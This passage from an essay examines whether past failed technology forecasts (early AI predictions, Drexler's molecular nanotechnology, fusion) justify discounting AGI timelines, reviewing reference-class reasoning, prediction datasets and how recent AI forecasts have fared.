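# Does failed technology hype discount AI timelines? Reference-class arguments from past AI predictions, nanotechnology and fusion

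## The argument from failed promises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. An AI timeline is a forecast of when developers will build AGI, given as a date or as probabilities by year. Timelines differ by decades, and one common reason for distrusting the short ones comes from past promises about technology and has little to do with how AI works. Enthusiasts promised decades ago that fusion power and molecular nanotechnology would change the world, and neither promise has come true yet. Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build products by placing molecules precisely. Earlier generations of AI researchers also missed their own predicted dates.

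Sceptics infer that forecasts of AGI deserve a discount. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Confident predictions of ambitious technologies have usually failed or run late.
2. Predictions of AGI belong to that class.
3. So forecasters should discount predictions of AGI.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that anyone could check with enough time. Most of the disagreement is over premise 2, which is a claim about resemblance.

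An everyday example can introduce the terms used in this kind of reasoning. Suppose a woman plans to finish her Christmas shopping a week early. If she expects to succeed because she has a list, knows the shops and has a free Saturday, she is taking the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case. But in nine of the last ten years she finished on 23 or 24 December. If she instead uses that record to predict another late finish, she is taking the outside view, also called reference class forecasting. Her ten past Christmases are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict it. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class, here nine times in ten. If she starts with a 90% chance of finishing late and then lowers it because she already has half the presents, the 90% is her prior, the probability she held before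 considering that evidence.

Forecasters generally think well of the outside view. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that, given equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Freitas-Groff (2023) quotes them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to defend applying the outside view to AI.

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, posted by a contributor called taw on the rationality forum LessWrong in about 2010, made a blunt version of the case against AI forecasts. Taw grouped belief in the singularity, a sudden remaking of the world by machine intelligence, with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and wrote that this class had a "consistent 0% success rate". Taw thought predictions that rest on technology which "isn't even remotely here" had done barely better. Readers could accept a very low probability, find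 a reference class in which superhuman AI looks likely, or explain why the outside view fails for questions like this one. Taw chose the first option, and most of the people who replied tried one of the other two.

### Whose failures?

People who cite failed hype as an argument against AGI may mean the record of AI itself, of other technologies, or of particular forecasters. These are different arguments, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

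Past AI forecasts are the closest match to current ones. Researchers named dates for human-level AI that have since passed, so one can compare their predictions with what happened, as Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did in their study of AI forecasts. But these researchers were all predicting the same event. If AGI turned out to be harder than everyone supposed in 1960, that single mistake would make a hundred forecasts wrong. Those failures would be much weaker evidence than the failure of a hundred separate technologies to arrive.

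Arguments from other technologies escape that problem, but they have to show that those technologies are relevantly similar to AI. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* compares how people talked about the two. In the 2000s people spoke of nanotechnology as a destiny, and in 2002 the US standards agency NIST projected a market of more than $1 trillion by 2015. The essay explicitly declines to predict that AI will fail, which is sensible because similar talk shows only that both fields attracted enthusiasts. Such examples also tend to be chosen because they failed. People asked to name an overhyped technology will pick one that disappointed, not the internet, which they stopped thinking of as a promise once it arrived. A fair base rate needs a list of technologies chosen without looking at how they turned out.

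A narrower argument concerns the records of individual forecasters. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reviews the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone close to 100%. Yudkowsky had earlier predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology, and had expected his own team to be able to build AGI before 2010. Defenders point out that he was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that nothing in the post implies people shouldn't worry about AI. The post supports deferring less to Yudkowsky, which matters mainly to people whose timelines rest on his authority.

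### Lower, later or wider

"Discounting" AI timelines can mean lowering the probability of AGI across the board, moving the expected date back, or widening the range of dates. The table applies each to an invented forecast.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Lower: halve every figure | 5% | 25% | 37.5% | 45% |
| Later: delay everything ten years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
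| Wider: keep the midpoint, spread the rest | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

In the first column, lowering and delaying both make AGI by 2030 less likely, while widening doubles the chance. So the claim that experts have always been wrong about this is not automatically a reason to relax. If past forecasters erred in every direction, nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and some of the probability belongs on early dates as well as late ones.

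In the discussion under an earlier post, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), Armstrong made a similar distinction between reference classes that reveal a systematic bias and those that only raise or lower the variance. The right correction depends on the pattern of failure. Forecasters should lower the probability if the technologies never arrive, move the date later if they reliably arrive late, and widen the range if the errors are scattered.

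People often push back their AI timelines because past technologies were late, without checking how late they were. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines someone who says that things take longer than people expect, decides that "2x longer seems good enough for now", and adds that he really should look for data. A factor of two may be right, but the fact that past technologies were late isn't enough to establish it.

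### One case, many classes

Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem. In the 2009 discussion, a commenter named Bongo gave the example of meeting a bear. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are dangerous. In reply, taw said that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so that class is even safer, and that "animals bigger than me" would be a better one. That is surely right about bears, but taw could only see it by knowing something about bears and why they hurt people.

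AGI is harder to place than a bear. Three classes come up repeatedly.

**Promised revolutions** are the reference class taw used, and their base rate depends heavily on what the class includes. The rate is close to zero if the class includes religious prophecies, but not if it includes hopes for industrial machinery, because industry did transform the world. Even an unbroken run of failures does not justify a probability of zero. Freitas-Groff handles small samples with a standard Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, under which *s* successes in *n* cases give an estimate of (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). Twenty failures in twenty cases would yield 0.5/21, or about 2.4%. Applied to lists of major inventions, this method gave a 1.25% to 17.8% chance that such an invention transforms society, depending on how one compiles the list. Those estimates concern the effects of inventions once they exist, so they are more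 relevant to whether AI will be a revolution than to when AGI will come.

**Goals of funded research fields.** This reference class groups AGI with other goals that funded scientists have pursued for decades. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* names "ambitious STEM technology" and "notable mathematical conjectures" as such classes. Such goals are sometimes reached after long delays and sometimes never, which suggests a modest probability spread over many years. Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy used this approach. *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the report's central estimates as 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, both far above anything taw had in mind.

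**Extensions of computing.** People once treated chess as a pinnacle of intelligence, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Language models have since passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. If AGI belongs with the other things people said computers could not do, these cases are a reason to expect it to arrive. But the nanotechnology essay draws the opposite conclusion from them, because each time the machine met the benchmark without having what people thought the benchmark would prove. A long list of tasks that computers have learned to do is good evidence that they will learn the next one, but weaker evidence about when a single system will do virtually all of them.

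So the same event looks hopeless, possible or probable depending on which reference class it is put in. Yudkowsky calls the resulting dispute "reference class tennis". In the replies to taw's post, he offered a reference class of his own, assigning taw's scepticism to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he gave a success rate of zero.

Yudkowsky's serious objection was about when reference-class forecasting works. He argued that it does well when a forecaster has a dozen past cases and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Predicting when someone will finish their Christmas shopping easily meets this test. Forecasts twenty years out do not, in his view, because there are a hundred classes to choose from and the choice determines the answer. The test is a good one, but it doesn't refute the hype argument as completely as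 he thought. Fusion reactors and molecular machines are also very different from each other, so AGI can differ from both and still belong in a class with them. However, the base rate for such a mixed class is a poor guide to any one member.

Yudkowsky also accused taw of holding that "on average, nothing ever happens for the first time", a rule that would have excluded the Wright brothers. Another commenter, patrissimo, thought this unfair, because clever people often announce that something amazing is about to happen and very often nothing does. CronoDAS asked whether we can do better than to predict that no perpetual motion machine will be built because none ever has been. We can, because physics gives independent reasons for calling such a machine impossible, whereas flight was known to be possible because birds already did it. Yudkowsky argued that a person in 1900 could have told the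 two cases apart without hindsight, but only by looking at details that a strict outside view excludes. He makes the same point about nuclear energy in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. Someone who classed the fission chain reaction among "amazing new energy sources" would have given it a tiny probability and been badly wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more generally sceptical in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The paper is about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but its reasoning partly applies to the date of AGI too. If an insurer bases its estimate of a driver's risk on a different set of past drivers, the estimate might shift by 20%, which is tolerable. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on a Greek exit from the euro,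 which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. They find no usable class for AI extinction, and say that in practice analysts choose one by intuition.

If there is no valid reference class for AI, and if that point extends to timelines, then believers in short timelines can't take a high base rate from the history of computing, nor can sceptics take a low one from nanotechnology. The lack of a valid reference class would be a reason to distrust every estimate, including the reassuring ones.

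Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the reference class problem eases when someone makes many predictions at once. This helps an insurer but not an AGI forecaster, because the problem remains for a single probability and the arrival of AGI is a single event.

### Why choose a class at all

A forecaster could respond to all this by giving up on reference classes and studying AI directly. The best argument against doing so is that people are bad at forecasting this way. In taw's estimate, even a fairly poor reference class beats the best inside view one can realistically expect. That is an opinion rather than a finding, but the worry behind it is sound. Someone who hopes for AGI, or has staked a career on it, will find reasons they consider good for believing that this time is different.

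Roko, another commenter on taw's 2010 post, suggested how a class guards against this. Things that share visible features tend to share hidden ones, and the hidden ones determine what happens next. If the boundary of the class is simple, the forecaster has little room to bend it towards the answer they want, but that protection is lost once the boundary includes several exceptions. So the restraint is strongest when the forecaster fixes the class before knowing what base rate it will produce. A sceptic who picks fusion and nanotechnology because they disappointed is choosing the class by its outcome, as is an enthusiast who picks chess and the internet because they succeeded.

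Forecasts based on long-range base rates have also been right at times. The commenter Larks pointed to repeated fears that economic growth would end because some resource, such as coal in the 1890s, was about to run out. The details looked persuasive each time, but a forecaster who ignored them and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly predicted growth of 2 or 3% a year. Yudkowsky conceded that these were good examples but suspected some cherry-picking, and countered with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the moon landing. Larks replied that none of those had shifted the trend in growth. By then they were arguing about different things, because growth can stay steady even as startling inventions appear. A base rate for growth is therefore not much of a guide to whether a particular machine will be built.

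Freitas-Groff's view is milder. He thinks a reference class should start a discussion and is abused when people use it to end one. Some classes are more plausible than others even when none is perfect, and comparing them shows which assumptions most affect the estimate. In his own exercise, the prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class. That range is huge, but the high figures come largely from treating AGI like a newly arrived intelligent species, so a reader who rejects that comparison can discount them.

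One suggestion in the 2009 discussion was to use only the cases that belong to all the candidate classes, a smaller but more relevant set. This works when there are plenty of cases. For AGI, a class of "funded research fields that promised a revolution through computing" may contain little besides AI, leaving the forecaster with one unfinished example.

Kokotajlo wants people to at least say which method they are using. He thinks "outside view" has come to include trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of its uses involve a reference class. The other uses benefit from a reputation that comes from reference classes. He uses "analogy" for comparisons with few cases and looser similarities. By that definition, "AGI is like nanotechnology" is an analogy. It may be a good one, but the forecasting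 research on base rates isn't evidence that it is reliable.

In the same 2009 discussion, the economist Robin Hanson proposed testing rules of thumb against historical data. He suggested collecting a history of disputed topics, coding each for the features that people cite as warning signs, and recording who turned out to be right.

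## How past AI predictions have fared

For AI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter have collected roughly the kind of history that Hanson proposed. They searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AGI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used those 95 to examine whether anyone was good at predicting when AGI would arrive.

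Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If someone named a year by which AGI had a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's year. A few people had predicted something short of AGI or well beyond it, and he didn't adjust their dates because the two kinds were about equally common. Phrases like "within thirty years" were ambiguous, because they could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range with its midpoint fifteen years away.

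The predicted dates varied widely, with some experts fifty years apart. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the old ones, but both conclusions were later questioned.

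They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a half-joking claim that people predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the expected death, so the law doesn't explain the clustering. Another explanation for the clustering around twenty years is that this is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough off that nobody can prove them wrong during their career. The clustering is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show the forecasters' motives.

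### Why experts might be bad at this

Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts do well on tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts and, above all, give quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AGI for 2040 may wait decades to find out and gets no second attempt. Forecasters can partly make up for the slow feedback by making interim predictions and checking them, but a surprising number relied on gut feeling.

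Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, meaning hard work and money, from insight, meaning ideas that nobody has had yet. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, usually come out near their announced dates, even though making one takes much creative work. Predicting when an insight will come is much harder. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it, even though they knew what they were trying to prove. Nobody has a list of the insights AGI needs. Forecasters who extrapolate from computing power to AGI should therefore argue that no insight is missing, and many did not.

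*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

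Armstrong and Sotala were right that it is hard to predict when an insight will come, but this one came earlier than expected. The proof also blurs their distinction between insight and grind. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In September OpenAI had solved another million-dollar Millennium problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, by running about 10,000 AI agents for up to 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If companies can produce some insights with computing power, then some of the work that seemed to require insight in 2012 can now be done by grind.

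An older reply to the insight argument, made in the survey paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular. This reply works only if AGI depends on many small advances, whose unpredictable timing can average out, rather than on one big idea.

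### A misread column

The finding that experts did no better than amateurs stood until May 2016. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. As Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), one of the eight columns recording the method behind each prediction was for "expert authority", and Armstrong and Sotala had read the 62 predictions marked in that column as 62 predictions by experts.

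The label "expert" seems to cover experts who offered only their intuition, along with amateurs who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons would have counted as a "non-expert". Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appear in both groups, so it is unsurprising that the groups looked alike. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field, separating people who work specifically on general AI from other AI researchers.

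| | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years off. They may know something the others don't, or optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research. Armstrong still found that every group except "others" preferred dates 10 to 25 years off, but called the data "incredibly sparse".

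AI Impacts also cleaned up the dataset by removing duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and adding a few missing predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting 65 predictions. The correlation between the date of a prediction and the number of years until its predicted AGI was only 0.13, so later predictions put AGI about as many years away as earlier ones did.

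Most of the predictions were less than twenty years apart, and it can be reasonable to keep predicting AGI the same number of years ahead. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year will give it even odds of arriving within about 23 years. If ten years pass without AGI and they see no reason to change the 3%, they will still give it even odds of arriving within the next 23 years or so.

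The 15 failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because predictions of short timelines can be proven wrong sooner. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this with an invented case. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AGI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, along with the twenty-year predictions from 1980 and 1990 and the thirty-year prediction from 1980. The failed predictions skew toward short timelines, in a ratio of 3:2:1, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time.

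The full set of predictions in this example is split evenly, so the failures, at 3:2:1, *should* look different from it. To make the full set 3:2:1 as well, nine more people in 2010 would have to make six ten-year predictions and three twenty-year ones. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found would then mean that forecasters had changed their habits, but the two inferred the opposite from it. AI Impacts doesn't put much weight on this argument, because its direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 found them similar.

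All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the median of 30 years, which is the clearest sign of change. If early forecasters were no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be one in 64.

### How optimistic was the field?

The usual evidence for early overconfidence is a handful of famous quotations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of them to their sources and put the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973.

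Some early predictions really were optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be able to take on the hardest problems in science by 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he guessed that an "ultraintelligent machine" would arrive in 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

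Other quotations are less reliable. Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and described a robot doing things it had never done.

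The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The most cautious answer was the most popular, and the only one that hadn't failed by 2022. The form didn't divide the 20-to-50-year range any further, which makes the median hard to compare with later surveys. Still, it is wrong to say that AI researchers in general expected AGI by 1990.

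AI Impacts found a similar gap in later decades. Median dates in surveys were roughly ten years later than those in public statements by comparable people, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. Lists of failed predictions therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

The second boom, in the early 1980s, is also poor evidence against AGI forecasts. Muehlhauser thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. The MIRI search found only three individual AGI predictions published between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other against overselling.

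Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the 65 predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. Many of these people talked to each other, so their errors are not independent. He was more impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 critique of AI he judges largely correct for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus reached his conclusions by examining the methods of the day, so this is a success for the inside view.

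### Forecasts that have come due

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they concern specific achievements. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The predicted dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

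Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than predicted and none later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. The predicted date for the median milestone had also moved three years later in the six years between surveys, so the researchers were partly doing what people accuse AGI forecasters of, which is always predicting that milestones are the same number of years away.

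The count of nine milestones early and none late needs a correction like the one AI Impacts made, but in the other direction. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so no milestone could have counted as late by 2023. A fairer test is to count the milestones reached before the date by which researchers gave them only a 10% chance. If the researchers were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should be reached that early, but eight already had been by 2023.

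The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores it published in 2025 for the first 38 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

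The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than they had expected. A general discount for technology hype would have improved their climate forecasts but made their AI forecasts worse, which is a problem for applying a discount from one technology to another.

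Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, erred in the same direction as the tournament's AI forecasts. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how soon developers could afford it. Her median date for AGI was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that she got the growth in spending and the fall in computing costs about right but badly underestimated how fast better algorithms would make training more efficient, putting the gain at about 30% a year when it was really about 200%.

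Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold her model implied. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. John Crox reran an updated version of the model with the measured rates and got 2030. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, then lowered it to be cautious, which made the forecast worse. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the retrospective's claim that her date was twenty years too late rests on a comparison with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong.

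The biggest surprises were in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem on the scale of the Millennium problems was about 2054. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected faster progress, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. This happened in September 2026. Williams notes that even after that, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of the year.

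Some recent predictions did come too early, especially those of famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
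- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The site aims to log the "loudest" predictions, so these five are not typical. Todd compared several groups' predictions over 18 months and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast, but actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as it described. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so his conclusion favors his own earlier view, though he also reports that his own forecasts were mostly too slow.

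The typical error in forecasts has changed direction, at least for what AI can do. The best-known forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were much too early. Since about 2022, researchers and superforecasters have mostly been too late, while company leaders have stayed a little early. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, according to Todd. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

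In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala advised being much less certain about any date for AGI, which means widening the range. This has worked better than adding a fixed delay would have. Anyone who added ten years for hype to the dates researchers gave in 2022 would have been even further off than the researchers were.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. According to Astral Codex Ten, serious discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to hit a dead end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets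 and from models based on computing power.

Surveys of researchers give later dates. In the latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, from 2023, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, so many of the researchers probably had no settled view. The 2023 survey also predates most of the progress described above.

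As of 2026, the central estimates for AGI from markets and computing models fall before 2046, less than twenty years away, so at least these forecasters aren't just moving the date back each year. That doesn't make them right, since Good's 1962 guess was also less than twenty years ahead, at 16. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field still lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and doing well on benchmarks and theorems is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting when AGI will arrive.

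## What became of nanotechnology, fusion and other promised technologies

AGI forecasts all concern one technology, so to learn how ambitious technologies usually turn out, we have to look at others. Molecular nanotechnology is a good first case because it attracted many of the people who now talk about AGI.

### Drexler's forecast

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler started from the fact that living cells are full of molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, follows the instructions in a strand of RNA to join amino acids into a protein. Drexler expected engineers to learn to design proteins, use protein machines to build "assemblers" that put molecules together under computer control, and use those assemblers to build better ones. He thought assemblers could also copy themselves, which would make them cheap, and that they would build spacecraft, clean up pollution and repair human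 cells.

In the book's chapter on lifespan, Drexler thought early cell repair machines likely "within several decades" and added that "Dates must remain mere guesses". This is vaguer than the promise of assemblers within thirty years that people sometimes remember. He did tell readers under thirty that they could look forward, at least tentatively, to medicine overtaking their ageing, and the oldest of those readers are now nearly seventy.

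Later forecasts had firmer dates. In 2002, Creative Loafing, an American weekly, reported one of Drexler's, and Elon University has another in its collection of old predictions. The Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas, discussed the other three in 2018.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Drexler | Large-scale applications | 2007 |
| 1993 | Drexler | Computer components of molecular size | About 2015 |
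| 1994 | Drexler | Benefits of nanotechnology | 2014 |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 |
| 2013 | James Burke, historian | Machines that make anything are common | 2042 |

Drexler's 1994 entry was a planning figure. He said it was conservative to plan on 20 years if you were hoping for the benefits, but on 10 if you were worried about a competitor developing the technology first. Only Burke's date is still in the future. The Foresight Institute itself wondered whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future".

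Researchers have built some impressive things at the nanoscale, but nobody has a molecular assembler. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, describe DNA folded into boxes, gears and rotors, and wires and logic gates made by manipulating silicon surfaces atom by atom. They found no unified field, and they regard scaling up as a huge barrier because building large objects from tiny parts creates many more chances for something to go wrong.

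Estimates of progress on Drexler's project differ. In Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, the physicist Richard Jones sees "close to zero progress". In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years after Drexler's book. At that pace, the whole project would take between 90 and 270 years. Hanson also noted that Drexler used the laws of physics to work out what engineers could eventually build, but that those laws are of little help in predicting how soon they will build it.

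Drexler dismissed the record of centuries of failed attempts to escape ageing as "simply irrelevant", because nobody had ever tried to build cell repair machines. Forty years later, that record looks like a better guide than his argument. People who say that AI's history is irrelevant because the methods are new reason the same way, although Drexler could only cite cells as evidence and they can cite working AI systems.

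### Why nobody has built an assembler

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought assemblers were impossible. His best-known objection was that a manipulator's fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to let go of what they picked up. Drexler said critics like Smalley had misunderstood his proposal.

Open Philanthropy looked into the dispute around 2015 and found no scientific consensus. A US National Academy of Sciences report had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rate of such machines. Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for them in the peer-reviewed literature. Most of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed, who included Drexler and Jones, found some form of the technology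 plausible in principle.

Jones thinks Drexler learned the wrong lesson from biology. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he explains that molecules in a cell constantly jostle, surfaces cling to each other, and water is so thick at that scale that nothing coasts. Cells use these conditions, with parts that bump around until they fit together and machines that work by changing shape. Drexler's designs resembled a factory, with stiff parts and mechanical arms. The particles that carried RNA in the covid vaccines are a success for the biological approach and look nothing like the assemblers Drexler proposed.

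Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but not that the kind Drexler proposed would work. Similarly, the human brain proves that AGI is possible, as people often argue, but it is no evidence that current AI methods will achieve it.

Drexler's supporters blame politics and money instead. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning about the dangers of nanotechnology. By the Foresight Institute's account, Smalley, the leading scientific spokesman for the US government's nanotechnology programme, saw the warning as a threat to the programme's funding. The programme's 2015 budget was over $1.5 billion, while the Foresight Institute's entire revenue in 2013 was about $814,000. "Nanotechnology" had come to mean mostly new materials and other small things, and the government money went to those. Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to build what Drexler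 had described.

Josh Hall, another supporter, has said that $1 billion a year for a decade would have been enough. Jones replies that in that case Europe or the Far East would have done it, since quarrels among American academics wouldn't have stopped them. His reply isn't decisive, because governments everywhere are reluctant to fund research that yields nothing useful until the end. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field, so he evidently thinks money was one constraint. But he also listed six practical obstacles in 2005 and has seen little progress on them since.

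The explanations are compatible. The problem was probably much harder than Drexler thought, and very few people were working on it. Nanotechnology is therefore good evidence that clever enthusiasts can badly underestimate a problem, but we can't infer much from it about what happens when a rich industry spends years on one.

### The same forecasters

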